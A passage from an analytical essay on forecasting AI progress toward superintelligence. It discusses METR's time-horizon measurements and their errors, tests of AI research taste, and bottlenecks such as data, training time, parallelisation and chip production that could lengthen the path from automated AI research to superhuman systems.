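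Lorica notes that METR found no obvious bottleneck to further acceleration in the next year. This is a reason to take the rising pace seriously, though a company that can keep adding chips may not hit the limits it would face with a fixed number of them.

The acceleration so far also counts toward the initial speed-up that Forethought expects from full automation. If software progress is already 2.35 times as fast as in 2020–2024, a further 3.4-fold increase would bring it to Forethought's median estimate of about 8 times.

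There is little evidence about the last stage of progress to superintelligence. METR studied progress on well-specified tasks at one AI company. Tadepalli points out that people with long timelines mostly doubt a different step, from AI that excels at AI research to AI that matches experts in every field, which may depend on data that AI companies don't have. Anthropic's speedup gives people who expected progress to stall at that step no reason to change their minds.

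### Acceleration and the four tests

A change in the pace of AI progress can be observed before AI research is fully automated, and METR has shown that outsiders can do this with a company's cooperation, but not quickly. A year of data produced an interval of 1.5 to 2.8, and if the pace were really climbing, the estimate would lag behind it. The lag is longer for anyone who sees only the models companies release.

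Evidence that AI has sped up AI progress mainly helps analysts judge when the interval between automated AI research and superhuman systems begins. They can use a faster pace to estimate the interval's length only if they know how much of the speedup came from AI labour, how much came from experiment compute, and how quickly research effort was growing at the time. They could then estimate returns to research effort from AI's own work, which would be far more useful than another estimate from the history of human research.

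Estimates of how much AI progress has sped up have moderate measurement error, and estimates of how much of that increase AI caused have large error. If progress is 1.4 times as fast as before and AI caused 44% of the increase, AI alone has sped it up by a factor of 1.2. If progress is 3 times as fast and AI caused 80% of the increase, that factor is 2.6. No public data rule out either case.

Still, this measure separates rival views better than AI's share of the work does. On the Amdahl view, overall progress should barely speed up while people still do the hardest parts of research. An AI-attributed acceleration of 1.2 is compatible with that view, but 1.7 already fits it poorly. People who expect a software explosion would have trouble explaining a pace that stayed at 1.9 for two more years while AI took over nearly all the research.

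## What do trends in task length and research judgement tell us?

Public AI models can now complete software tasks that take a human expert about a working week, and the length of task they can complete doubles roughly every four months. They do much worse when the work calls for judgement. Task length mainly helps forecasters predict when AI research will be fully automated. Research judgement matters more for how long it then takes to reach superhuman systems, but the tests of it are few and narrow.

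### How METR measures task length

METR introduced the time horizon in March 2025. David Rein, one of the researchers behind it, explains why in the AXRP podcast interview *David Rein on METR Time Horizons*. Most benchmarks cover a narrow range of difficulty, so models go from failing to near-perfect scores, and results can't be compared across benchmarks. Models could also answer doctoral-level science questions but still fail at simple errands. METR's *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025) attributes such failures to task length, because AI agents seem to struggle more with stringing many actions together than with any single step. The time a person needs for a task is a rough proxy for the number of steps.

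METR's set had about 230 tasks in early 2026, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. In one of the shortest, the solver reads a few file names and picks the file likely to contain a password. In a medium-length task, the solver writes 20 or 30 lines of code to process a small data file, which takes an experienced data scientist a few minutes. In one of the long tasks, the solver has to restore the scrambled numbers that a neural network uses to represent its inputs. That kind of work takes a machine-learning engineer about eight hours.

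METR times the tasks by paying skilled professionals to do them as fast as they can, with the same instructions and tools as the AI. It then takes the geometric mean of the successful times, so that one very slow person doesn't dominate the result. If one person needs an hour and another needs four, the task counts as two hours long. Where nobody has completed a task, a researcher estimates its length.

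Each model then attempts every task several times, and METR fits a curve to the results. In a March analysis of its own method, METR (2026) gives a formula that simplifies to:

chance of success = 1 ÷ (1 + (t ÷ h)^β)

Here t is the time a human needs and h is the 50% time horizon. When t equals h, the chance is one-half. The exponent β describes how sharply success falls as tasks get longer, and it also fixes the 80% horizon:

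80% horizon = h × (¼)^(1/β)

Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, from February 2026, had a 50% horizon of about 12 hours but an 80% horizon of a little over one hour, which corresponds to a β of about 0.6. If β had been 1, its 80% horizon would have been about three hours.

A model's 50% horizon is the task length at which it succeeds about half the time overall, but its chance of success varies from task to task. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* gives the example of GPT-5, whose horizon was a little over two hours. On tasks of 90 minutes to three hours, it always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third, and had mixed results on the rest. A company that ran more copies of such a model would gain only on the tasks with mixed results, and only if it could tell the good attempts from the bad.

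### From seven months to under four

In METR's original data, which ran from 2019 to early 2025, the time horizon doubled about every seven months. Recent growth has been faster. In August 2025, Ryan Greenblatt put the doubling time at 185 days in 2024 and 135 days in 2025, in *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*. After METR added longer tasks in January 2026, the forum post *METR Time Horizons* estimated growth at tenfold a year, up from about threefold before 2024.

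In its latest update, published on 20 November 2026, METR added more open-ended tasks and tasks that would take people far longer than any in the original set (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*). According to The Information, recent models such as OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take people about a working week, and the length of task that models can finish doubles every 3.6 months (Faisal, 2026, *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work*).

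| Estimate | Doubling time | Growth in a year |
| --- | --- | --- |
| METR, 2019 to early 2025 | 7 months | 3.3-fold |
| Greenblatt, for 2024 | 185 days | 3.9-fold |
| Greenblatt, for 2025 up to August | 135 days | 6.5-fold |
| *METR Time Horizons*, early 2026 | 3.6 months | 10-fold |
| METR's update, November 2026 | 3.6 months | 10-fold |

The early-2026 post predicted that growth would slow in 2026 or 2027. It argued that companies had been expanding reinforcement learning from a small base, and could not keep doing so once it used a sizeable fraction of their compute. The November figure shows no slowdown yet.

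If the horizon is now 40 hours and keeps doubling every 3.6 months, it will reach about 1,550 hours by mid-2028, or nine months of full-time work. With the original seven-month doubling time, it would be less than seven weeks. Nobody knows what a company could do without its researchers if AI had a nine-month horizon on such tasks, so even the faster figure is not a forecast of full automation.

### Why long horizons are hard to measure

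The test tasks are now almost too easy to measure how long a task the latest models can complete. In *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (2026), Cotra notes that the 12-hour estimate for Opus 4.6 had a 95% confidence interval of 5.3 to 66 hours. In May, METR warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with the tasks it had at the time.

Long tasks are scarce because they are expensive to time. The January set contained 31 tasks of eight hours or more, and METR (2026) had human times for only five of them and used estimates for the rest. With so few long tasks, a handful can change the result. When METR left out the 15% of tasks that are publicly available, Opus 4.6's horizon fell from 12 hours to just over seven. The drop came almost entirely from a few public tasks about optimising machine-learning code, at which the model was unusually good. Anthropic told METR that it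 had not trained on those tasks.

The fitted curve also distorts the horizon estimates. Models occasionally fail very easy tasks, which flattens the whole curve and raises the 50% horizon. When METR changed the data so that Opus 4.6 passed every task under 15 minutes, its 50% horizon fell from 12 hours to nine, even though the altered record was strictly better. Its 80% horizon almost doubled, to over two hours. Other reasonable curves lower recent 50% horizons by up to 35%.

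Errors in the human task times probably also inflate recent 50% horizons. METR found that 80% of its researchers' estimates were within a factor of four of the true length, and when estimates are noisy, the longest ones are more likely than not to be too high. Correcting for this might lower the horizons of leading models by about 30%, but METR could not rule out any reduction from zero to 60%. However, METR leaves out people's failed attempts, and counting them would raise horizons by 28–47%, according to *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026).

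These errors matter less for the trend than for the level. In ErnestScribbler's reanalysis, the doubling time changed by less than 10% under every variation, while a systematic error in the human times could shift all horizons by a factor of 2.3. At the current pace, horizons grow by that factor in about four months, so the error is tolerable for dating a milestone. The reanalysis could not check for one bias that would affect the trend. If METR gave the harder tasks to more skilled people, those tasks look shorter than they are, and the true horizon has grown faster than the chart shows.

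Equal steps on the scale may also differ in difficulty. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, refitted the results of 26 AI systems on 228 tasks without assuming that difficulty rises steadily with the logarithm of human time. Between two and 30 minutes, longer tasks were barely harder for AI. Going from three minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to five hours, though both are tenfold gains. Models moved past this easier range around 2024, so the faster growth that followed is more impressive than it looks on the chart.

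Adding longer tasks will solve the problem only temporarily. Timing a person on a nine-month task takes nine months, and at the current pace the horizon would grow nearly sixfold in that time.

### Clean tasks and real work

METR designs its tasks so that an outsider can understand them and a program can score them. A two-hour task is one that a new hire or freelancer could do in two hours, rather than someone who already knows the project. METR has found that AI does worse on messier tasks, and that it succeeds much less often when people judge the work as a whole instead of running automatic checks.

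Recent tests show the same gap. Epoch AI tried six models on work its own staff needed done. According to Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, none met Epoch AI's standard for employees, even though two had the highest scores on its capabilities index.

OpenAI's data allow a rough estimate of the gap in AI research. Its agents completed 46% of two-to-four-hour research tasks unaided, which would put their 50% horizon on real research at about three hours, a thirteenth of a working week. At 3.6 months per doubling, a 13-fold increase takes a little over a year. The comparison is loose, because OpenAI's researchers know their projects well and get more done in three hours than METR's outsiders would. But it suggests that agents reach a given horizon in the laboratory about a year after they reach it on METR's tasks, provided that both horizons grow at the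 same rate. METR did find similar exponential trends in other fields, although the horizons themselves differed greatly in length.

### How long a horizon is enough?

An automated coder might need a horizon of a month, a year or a century. Daniel Kokotajlo of the AI Futures Project used to think it would need an 80% horizon of three years of human work, but he cut this to one year after seeing what Opus 4.6 could do (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026, *Q1 2026 Timelines Update*). In the same update, he shortened his estimate of the horizon's doubling time from 5.5 months to four and moved his median date for an automated coder from late 2029 to mid-2028.

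How much the requirement matters depends on the shape of the curve. The dates in this table are new calculations that start from Opus 4.6's 80% horizon of about 1.1 hours in February 2026, use Kokotajlo's doubling time of four months, and count a year of work as 2,000 hours.

| 80% horizon required | If every doubling takes 4 months | If each doubling takes 10% less time than the last |
| --- | --- | --- |
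| One month | July 2028 | November 2027 |
| One year | September 2029 | May 2028 |
| Three years | March 2030 | July 2028 |
| One hundred years | December 2031 | November 2028 |
| Unlimited | Never | June 2029 |

Kokotajlo's cut from three years to one therefore brings the date forward by six months on a steady exponential and by two months on the steeper curve. The choice between the curves moves the date by well over a year. In August, Lifland and colleagues called this choice one of the measure's two major weaknesses, because people disagree strongly about it and reach very different dates.

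The length of tasks AI can complete might grow faster than exponentially. Someone who can run a one-year project can usually run a two-year project too, since both need the same planning and the same ability to notice and recover from mistakes. If AI learns those skills, each further doubling should come more easily, and length should eventually stop being an obstacle. However, when METR compared the two types of curve on its data up to March 2025, an exponential fitted much better than a hyperbola.

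Growth has sped up since then, which fits the steeper curve but could also reflect a single change of pace when reasoning models arrived. The latest figures slightly favour a single change. If each doubling had taken 10% less time than the last, the doubling time would have fallen from 3.6 months in early 2026 to about 2.6 by November, but the November estimate was again 3.6. However, these estimates average over many months, so a change would take time to show up in them.

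### When the slope also bears on the interval

The trend in time horizon mainly helps estimate when AI research will be fully automated, because progress after that depends on research ideas and chips. If several assumptions hold, its slope can also help estimate how long it will then take to reach superhuman systems.

Superintelligence has to beat people at virtually every cognitive task, so the interval can't end until AI has mastered the fields where it is weakest. METR expects horizons across all economically valuable tasks to differ by several orders of magnitude. Suppose that when research is fully automated, AI's horizon in its weakest important field is a thousandth of what it needs. Closing that gap would take ten doublings, or three years at the current rate of one every 3.6 months. If automated research made progress eight times as fast, it would take four and a half months.

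This calculation assumes that the horizon in weak fields keeps doubling as fast as it does in coding. That is doubtful, because the acceleration Epoch AI found was mainly in programming and mathematics. The calculation also assumes that companies have suitable training data for the weak fields, and that a finite horizon is enough to surpass the best humans. A forecaster who accepts these assumptions should track the horizon in AI's weakest fields, since the coding horizon will already be far longer than needed.

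### Testing research taste

Research taste is likely to be the main constraint once coding is automated, so a good test of it would improve estimates of the interval more than another data point on the coding chart would.

The most direct test so far comes from Wen, Si and colleagues (2025), in *Predicting Empirical AI Research Outcomes with Language Models*. They gave language models pairs of competing ideas from AI conference papers, such as two ways of getting past a chatbot's safeguards, and asked which had done better on a set of benchmarks. The test had 1,585 pairs. In each pair, at least one idea was published after the models' training data ended, so the models could not just recall the answer.

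Wen and colleagues fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4.1 on the outcomes of 6,000 older pairs of ideas and gave it a tool for finding related papers. It then picked the better idea 77% of the time. Without fine-tuning, GPT-4.1 scored about 52%, and OpenAI's reasoning model o3 did little better. Wen and colleagues showed each pair in both orders and counted an answer as right only if the model chose the better idea both times. A model that guessed independently each time would have scored 25%, so the models without fine-tuning may already have had some ability to judge research ideas, although Wen and colleagues call those models' results no better than random guessing.

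They also recruited 25 researchers who work on language models and gave them 45 pairs, with five people judging each.

| Who judged the 45 pairs | Correct | Share |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Fine-tuned GPT-4.1 with paper search | 29 | 64.4% |
| Best researcher on each topic | 27 | 60.0% |
| Majority vote of five researchers | 22 | 48.9% |

This is weaker evidence of superhuman taste than it first appears. With 45 pairs, the margin of error on the model's score is about 14 percentage points, and it beat the best researchers by two pairs, though their score is somewhat inflated because Wen and colleagues picked them by their results on those same pairs. The researchers spent about nine minutes on each answer and scored no better than chance, so the exercise may have little in common with how they judge their own projects. Still, the model also got 63.6% right on unpublished projects that it could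 not have seen.

How the model learned may matter more than its score. Training on outcomes alone worked, while training on the model's own written reasoning left its score at 48%. This kind of research taste seems to come from seeing many results. AI companies have private records of their experiments, including unpublished failures, so they may be able to train research taste faster than public tests suggest. A follow-up, *Teaching Language Models to Forecast Research Success Through Comparative Idea Evaluation* (2026), trains much smaller models in a similar way, on 11,488 pairs from 724 benchmark leaderboards.

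However, tests with two options can't measure taste far beyond the human level. A company that can try only one idea from each pair picks the better one half the time by guessing and every time with perfect judgement, so perfect taste at most doubles its success rate over guessing. The AI Futures Model originally assumed a larger gap, 3.7-fold, between a median researcher and one of the very best. To measure a gap that large, a test would have to offer a long list of ideas with only a few good ones.

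Choosing between two finished ideas also leaves out the harder part of taste, which is coming up with something worth testing. METR tried to measure this in its November update by having models design new evaluations of AI and asking its own researchers to score them. The researchers considered none of the evaluations useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarises a report in MIT Technology Review. Models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

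A score of zero shows a gap but not how fast it is closing, because two models could both score zero even if one is much closer to success. Toner and colleagues warned that tests of setting research directions might show little until shortly before full automation, and METR's result is what such a test would show before then. Ranking the designs from worst to best, with some human designs included, would show progress sooner.

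### From taste to a forecast

The AI Futures Model's forecast of when a superhuman AI researcher will arrive depends on how good AI's research judgement, or taste, is now and how much it improves as effective compute grows. In a simple version of the calculation, using the model's original median values, the best researchers get 3.7 times as much out of each experiment as the median researcher, a gap of 1.9 doublings of taste. Each doubling of effective compute brings a quarter of a doubling of taste, so AI would need about 7.5 doublings of effective compute, a 190-fold increase, to go from the median researcher's level to that of the best. At the historical rate of about tenfold a year, that would take 27 months.

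The table shows how this changes with AI's starting level and the pace of progress, assuming that taste among researchers follows a bell curve on a logarithmic scale.

| Overall pace of AI progress | Starting level with the median researcher | Starting ahead of only 16% of researchers |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Historical rate | 27 months | 36 months |
| 1.4 times as fast | 20 months | 26 months |
| 1.9 times as fast | 14 months | 19 months |

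METR found that Anthropic's progress has roughly doubled in speed, which roughly halves the time needed to reach a given level of capability, even if progress never speeds up again. This explains much of the AI Futures Project's sudden change of view in November. Lifland and colleagues extended the recent rate of improvement in a straight line and projected a superhuman AI researcher in July or September 2027, depending on whether they allowed for uncertainty in the parameters. When they instead extrapolated the uplift that staff report, assuming exponential growth, they got mid-2028.

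Their full model gave a median of February 2027 when they kept only the simulations that matched the current acceleration. Those simulations usually start with AI that has better research taste. In the typical one, AI already has the judgement of a median researcher in September 2026, and its work then speeds up further progress. That starting level is hard to accept given METR's judgement tasks, in which the models never designed a useful evaluation. A median researcher at METR would presumably design one now and then. This evidence supports the right-hand column of the table, but it isn't conclusive because it covers only one kind of task at one organisation.

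The straight-line dates also imply that taste improves faster than the original values do. Going from a median researcher to the best in ten to twelve months, at 1.9 times the historical pace, requires taste to double 0.30 to 0.36 times for each doubling of effective compute, instead of 0.25 times. If the whole difference lies in taste, the rate is close to 0.32, the level above which better taste alone would keep progress accelerating after full automation. Faster-improving taste would then be the cause of both an early date and a short interval.

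This would be hard to check with data. At the current pace, a year's progress makes AI's choice of experiments about three times as valuable if the rate is 0.25, and about four times as valuable if it is 0.32. Nobody has yet converted a test score into value per experiment. A company could try this by giving several generations of models the same compute budget on the same unfamiliar research problem, having people or a fixed coding model do the programming, and comparing how far each generation gets.

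### Task length, taste and the four tests

Anyone can track the time horizon before full automation, and its doubling time is one of the steadier numbers in the field. Errors in its level shift a forecast by months. Its weaknesses are that its causal link to the interval is weak and that we don't know what horizon full automation requires. It also does little to distinguish between the rival views, because someone who expects automation to stall on the hardest parts of research can accept a horizon of months on tasks with checkable answers. The gap between the horizon on those tasks and the horizon on real research distinguishes them better. If the two horizons are 13-fold apart now and still 13-fold apart in a year, the longer one is a fair guide to the trend in real research. If the gap widened to 100-fold, that would support the view that judgement will hold back progress.

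Research taste has a close causal link to the speed of AI progress, which task length lacks. It affects both the approach to full automation and the pace afterwards. One side expects taste to improve along with everything else, while the other expects it to lag far behind. So far, however, measurement error is larger than the differences that matter. One test put a 2025 model slightly ahead of experts, another put the models of late 2026 at zero, and neither is precise enough to distinguish a rate of 0.25 from one of 0.32.

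## What could delay superintelligence without showing up in these measures?

Nearly all the measures so far describe AI research itself, but superintelligence also has to beat the best people at virtually every other cognitive task, including designing clinical trials and negotiating treaties. A company could automate its research on schedule, with high returns to research effort and plenty of chips for experiments, and still wait years for AI that can do all of these tasks. Skill at AI research may not carry over to fields where feedback is slow or vague, and this is the delay current measures are most likely to miss. Training time and the difficulty of putting millions of AI researchers to use at once could also add months or years.

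### From AI research to everything else

In the AI Futures Model, the step from a superhuman AI researcher to top-expert-dominating AI is one more milestone of AI research. Tadepalli points out that if this assumption is right, any sign that AI is speeding up AI research is also a sign that superintelligence is near. People with long timelines mostly reject the assumption, so METR's findings about Anthropic need not change their minds. Tadepalli finds a bottleneck at this step plausible but says he hasn't thought about it enough to take a side, so his argument removes a reason to expect superintelligence soon but doesn't show that it will come late.

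The opposing assumption is also reasonable, because people become good doctors or diplomats from far less data than language models need. Better ways of learning must therefore exist, and automated researchers could look for them. Cunningham and colleagues describe how an AI built to raise benchmark scores could discover algorithms that learn from very few examples and keep learning while in use. The disagreement is about whether AI lacks a method or lacks information. Research can supply a method, but finding out what a new drug does to patients over five years requires observing them for that long.

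Cunningham and colleagues put the problem into their growth model by splitting capability in two. Narrow capability helps find better algorithms, so it feeds back into research. Broad capability produces economic value but does not feed back. Software can then accelerate while broad capability does not. For both to accelerate, the following must hold:

strength of the research loop + change in pass-through > 1

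The strength of the loop is the percentage by which software progress speeds up when software gets 1% better. Pass-through is how much broad capability gains from that 1% improvement, and the second term is the percentage by which pass-through changes with the same improvement. If the loop's strength is 1.2 and pass-through falls by 0.3% for each 1% of software improvement, the sum is 0.9. Software then keeps accelerating while progress in broad capability slows.

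Cunningham and colleagues' best guess is that pass-through stays roughly constant, because benchmark scores have risen steadily with each multiplication of training compute. But benchmarks cover vague tasks badly, so the scores are weak evidence about the fields in dispute. They also think that, in the near term, a self-sustaining acceleration is more likely in narrow capabilities than in broad ones.

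A measure of AI progress could go to infinity without producing general superintelligence. Ord gives the example of the average time between a system's mistakes, which becomes infinite when the system reaches 100% accuracy. He considers METR's time horizon somewhat similar. An AI with an infinite horizon would be perfectly reliable on the kinds of tasks in the test, but it might still lack creativity or the ability to learn from a few examples. Unlimited effective compute might not be enough either, since much recent progress came from training on tasks whose answers software can check.

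AI may be weaker outside coding and AI research partly because of what companies have chosen to work on. *The Goodhart Singularity* (Reed, 2026) argues that the industry once pursued general intelligence but has converged on those two fields. If companies have simply neglected the others, they could assign their automated researchers to them later, and the gap might close quickly.

To detect a transfer problem early, evaluators could test successive models in fields for which the developer had done no special training, have experts judge the work, and compare the gains with those on AI research tasks. If research skill improved twice as fast as before while the other skills improved at their old rate, forecasters should expect superintelligence to take longer. The evidence so far suggests this pattern, since the acceleration Epoch AI found was concentrated in programming and mathematics.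 *What Improves, Who Drives It* (2026), a research roadmap for self-improving AI, lists transfer between fields as a question for future work.

### Data that nobody has collected

Chan and colleagues warn that after 2028, new internet data will probably arrive too slowly to sustain AI progress even at today's pace. Human demonstrations are also less useful for teaching a system that already outperforms people. In mathematics and coding, companies avoid both problems by having models make their own attempts and learn from the ones that succeed. This method suits AI research well because an agent can change code, run it and see whether the change helps. In biology, the feedback may be slower, noisier and more expensive.

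Suppose mastering a field takes 20 rounds of trial and error, each building on the results of the last. AI could finish within a day if each round takes an hour, but would need five years if each takes three months, however fast it thinks. A company could run more trials in each round, but only better simulations or learning more from each trial would reduce the number of real-world rounds. Ord notes that some knowledge is hard to obtain because people can't put it into words or it depends on a particular context.

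Researchers disagree about how far data already limits progress. Cunningham and colleagues cite Beren Millidge's argument that most algorithmic progress has been progress in data. Better filtering of pretraining data is probably a one-time gain, but AI could help make new training tasks for later stages, so the supply of those tasks might keep growing. Cunningham and colleagues also cite research suggesting that better algorithms mostly let models learn more from existing data, in which case a data shortage would matter less.

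Spending on data in each field would be a useful early sign. Cunningham and colleagues found hardly any estimates of it, but they suggest piecing some together from suppliers such as Surge AI and Scale AI. If companies paid medical or legal specialists more and more while their models barely improved at that work, data would probably be the constraint. If the models improved without such spending, that would suggest general research skill transfers.

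### Waiting for the next model

A better pretraining method helps only after someone has trained a model with it, and Chan and colleagues say training runs currently take three months or more. *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) models this delay separately, as the time between an improvement in capability and the resulting increase in research productivity. Two companies with the same returns to research effort could therefore take very different amounts of time to reach superintelligence.

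Ord calls the time for one trip around the feedback loop the generation time. He illustrates its importance with a 1985 example by the computer scientist Ray Solomonoff. Suppose AI does the research that doubles computing speed, and each doubling makes the AI researchers twice as fast. If the first doubling takes two years, the next takes one year, the one after that six months, and infinitely many would fit into four years. Any minimum generation time, even a single day, would keep the number of doublings in that period finite.

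In Ord's model, growth goes to infinity in a finite time only if generation times shrink quickly enough for infinitely many generations to fit into that time, and the gains add up without limit. Each generation's gain can stay the same or even shrink slowly. Ord considers it very unlikely that generation times can get arbitrarily close to zero. Developing a successor to the machines that print the most advanced chips takes decades, and designing better pretraining takes months. An agent can rewrite the software around a model in seconds, but those gains would soon run out if the model itself stayed the same.

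Ord therefore expects an explosion to pass through three phases. Automation first shortens each generation, so the growth rate climbs. Once generations are as short as they can get, growth settles into a very fast but steady exponential, then levels off as AI approaches some limit.

In Chan and colleagues' example with returns of about 1.39, a minimum generation time could greatly slow progress. If each generation took at least three months and brought one doubling of software, nine doublings would take 29 months instead of 17, and twenty would take 62 months instead of 19. But a generation could bring more than one doubling. Greenblatt guesses that superintelligent researchers would require a million-fold gain in effective compute. The table shows how long that would take with different generation times and gains per generation. These are new calculations.

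| Gain per generation | Generations needed | At three months each | At one month each | At one week each |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2-fold | 20 | 5 years | 20 months | 20 weeks |
| 4-fold | 10 | 2.5 years | 10 months | 10 weeks |
| 10-fold | 6 | 18 months | 6 months | 6 weeks |
| 100-fold | 3 | 9 months | 3 months | 3 weeks |

Companies can get around long training runs mainly by continuing to improve the same model through post-training, or by using more efficient methods to train for less time. If software becomes four times as efficient between two runs, for example, the next run can take half as long and still use twice the effective compute. Chan and colleagues say it is unclear how far either approach can go. Allowing for retraining hardly changed the results of Forethought's simulations, so the delay from retraining is probably a bigger problem for forecasts in which software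 doubles every few weeks.

Ord suggests requiring leading companies to report their generation times, especially for pretraining and for reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable answers. These would add information because growth rates alone can't show whether progress is heading for infinity. A measure of AI that grew by 10% one month, 20% the next and 30% the month after would be growing faster than any exponential, but not necessarily towards infinity. Ord also shows that no measurement over a limited period can confirm or rule out an explosion without strong assumptions about what happens later. This limit applies to every estimate of r. An explosion that never approaches infinity could still be very fast, since research at ten times human speed would fit a decade of progress into a year.

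### Too many researchers to use at once

Full automation could give a company millions of AI researchers before it has useful work for them all. Trammell (2026), head of economics at Epoch AI, argues in *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity* that standard growth models ignore this. In those models, doubling the number of researchers always speeds up progress by the same factor, so enough researchers could make technology advance arbitrarily fast. Trammell gives the example of a robot factory. No number of today's engineers, using today's tools, could double its productivity in ten minutes, because they have to find, build and test improvements in sequence.

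Trammell's model adds what he calls parallelization technology, meaning the tools and methods for dividing up research, coordinating it and combining the results. Whichever is scarcer, researchers or this technology, limits progress. There are three cases:

- If parallelization technology improves at least as fast as the research workforce grows, the standard forecast of an explosion is unchanged.
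- If it improves more slowly than that but faster than technology overall, an explosion still happens, but later.
- If it improves only fast enough for ordinary exponential growth, automation may raise the growth rate once without making it climb indefinitely.

So r above 1 is no longer enough for an explosion, although r below 1 still rules one out in this model.

A limit on how many researchers the company can use productively would also reduce the initial speed-up. With Forethought's values, going from 2,000 researchers to 20 million makes software progress about 16 times as fast. With a limit of 200,000, it would be about four times as fast. Making each researcher think faster would avoid some of the coordination problem, but researchers would still have to wait for experiments whose steps must run in order.

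Automated researchers should be easier to coordinate than human ones, because new copies can start with the same knowledge and share code and experiment records immediately. Trammell expects this to bring a large one-time gain. But copies of one model tend to make the same mistakes. He suggests that a hundred Einsteins might have taken longer to advance quantum mechanics than one Einstein and one Bohr.

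In an early experiment, *AgentRxiv* (2025) compared one automated laboratory with three that worked in parallel on a mathematics benchmark and shared their findings. The single laboratory wrote 40 papers and reached 78.2% accuracy at a cost of $92. The three wrote 120 papers and reached 79.8% for about $280. The three reached given scores sooner, but tripling the number of papers added only 1.6 percentage points. The small gain doesn't show how much work the laboratories duplicated, because each extra point may also have been harder to gain.

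To separate the two effects, Trammell proposes giving larger and larger groups of agents the same problem, such as making NanoGPT training more efficient, for the same length of time. Researchers could find the group size at which extra agents start mostly repeating each other's work, and test whether better coordination tools raise it. If that size grew more slowly than the number of agents companies can run, that would be an early sign of a longer interval. Trammell says hardly anyone has studied the question, so even a small experiment would be informative.

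### Tasks that stay with people

Full automation by definition leaves no research task that only people can do, so tasks that are hard to automate mainly delay the start of the interval. They can still lengthen it if companies keep people in charge of some steps, by choice or because the law requires it. Cunningham and colleagues similarly distinguish research that AI could do as well as people at the same cost from research that companies have handed over to AI. People may also keep doing work outside AI companies, such as building data centres or running medical trials, for much longer.

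How much this matters depends on how fast the remaining human share shrinks. Once AI does its part almost instantly, companies would have to halve the human share every year to double the overall speed every year.

Davidson, Halperin and colleagues (2026) reach a similar result in *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?*, using a model of the whole economy. Research in each sector can make research in others more productive, and higher output pays for more research. Growth becomes explosive, meaning the growth rate keeps rising, if these two feedback loops together overcome diminishing returns. This can still happen when there are tasks AI can't do, as long as companies automate new tasks quickly enough.

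*Supercharging AI into explosive growth*, a column on the research by the same four economists, explains that the condition depends on labour's share of income, diminishing returns in each technology sector, and the share of tasks AI has taken over. If AI did the same share of tasks in every sector, 8% would be enough to double long-run growth and 13% would be enough for explosive growth.

These thresholds are surprisingly low because the basic model uses the Cobb–Douglas formula, in which abundant AI work can always partly make up for scarce human work. If some human tasks are indispensable, adding more AI workers has less and less effect, and growth trails off. Just above the threshold, explosive growth could also take many decades to arrive. In a simple simulation that leaves out bottlenecks, full automation of software research and 5% automation elsewhere produce infinite growth within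 six years. The model breaks down at that point, so the result doesn't predict when superintelligence will arrive.

Forecasters could track how long each kind of task takes to become fully automated. Anthropic's automation index covers 378 categories of research work, so the company could publish the ones where automation has hardly increased. If people still had to do the work in the same few categories after several generations of models, a rising average would make full automation look closer than it was.

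### Detecting a loop that sustains itself

Cunningham and colleagues define self-sustaining acceleration as AI progress that keeps speeding up without more human researchers, training compute or other outside inputs. Companies keep adding all of these, so nobody can observe the condition directly. It can be calculated from three quantities:

returns to research effort × response of research effort to AI capability × response of AI capability to software efficiency > 1

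They put the first at about 1 and the third at about 6.5, in units based on the Epoch Capabilities Index. The second must then be above 1 ÷ 6.5, or about 0.15, which gives their threshold of 15% more research effort per index point. The second is also the hardest to measure. Cunningham and colleagues suggest calculating it by multiplying the share of research spending that goes to running AI researchers by the value of greater ability relative to more copies.

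Older estimates put that number at 0.15 to 0.3, which means that one extra index point is equivalent to having 16–35% more copies. At 0.3, the loop sustains itself only if running AI researchers takes up at least 51% of research spending. At 0.15, even 100% is not quite enough. If returns to research effort were 1.5 instead of 1, the required shares would fall to 34% at 0.3 and 68% at 0.15. These new calculations are rough, because the estimates come from older models on different tasks and the method assumes that companies divide their budgets efficiently, but they show why the missing data on this spending matter.

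Cunningham and colleagues also want companies to report what share of technical advances AI produces, and to run randomised trials that measure the benefit of extra capability. Comparing researchers who use the newest model with others who use the previous one would give a figure closer to the one used in the formula than another comparison of AI with no AI. Cunningham and colleagues think that tracking this product and projecting when it might pass 1 is arguably the most important measurement for judging whether acceleration will sustain itself. Even if the product passed 1, a shortage of data or reliance on humans for some tasks could later bring it back down.

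Two of the paper's co-authors write in a July research note for METR (2026) that they don't find the evidence for any of the possible bottlenecks overwhelming and cannot rule out a long and rapid acceleration. That is a good reason not to add up every delay as though all were certain, especially since several could overlap. For example, a company can collect data while it waits for a training run.

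### AI that makes more chips

AI could also shorten the interval in a way that measures of software progress miss, by improving chips and producing more of them. Forethought estimates the chance that each feedback loop could sustain accelerating progress by itself:

| Feedback loop | Chance |
| --- | --- |
| Better AI software | About 50% |
| Better chip technology | About 65% |
| Greater chip production | About 80% |

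Forethought thinks acceleration is even more likely when all three work together. Davidson and colleagues also find that automating a task in hardware research does about ten times as much to bring on explosive growth as automating one in the production of ordinary goods and services. This is because returns to hardware research have diminished much less than returns in other sectors.

However, the hardware loops are much slower to start, since factories take years to build. They would hardly affect a six-month interval but could greatly shorten a ten-year one. Suppose software stopped improving when AI was still ten doublings of effective compute short of superintelligence. If training compute doubled every year, the remaining progress would take ten years. If AI made each doubling take 20% less time than the last, that progress would take four and a half years.

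Better models can also bring in revenue that pays for more chips, even if AI doesn't help design or make them. Cunningham and colleagues consider it self-evident that this is already happening. Local opposition to data centres works against it. Cunningham and colleagues cite *The Economist*'s count of at least 20 American data centre projects cancelled in the first three months of 2026, and $85 billion worth cancelled over three years.

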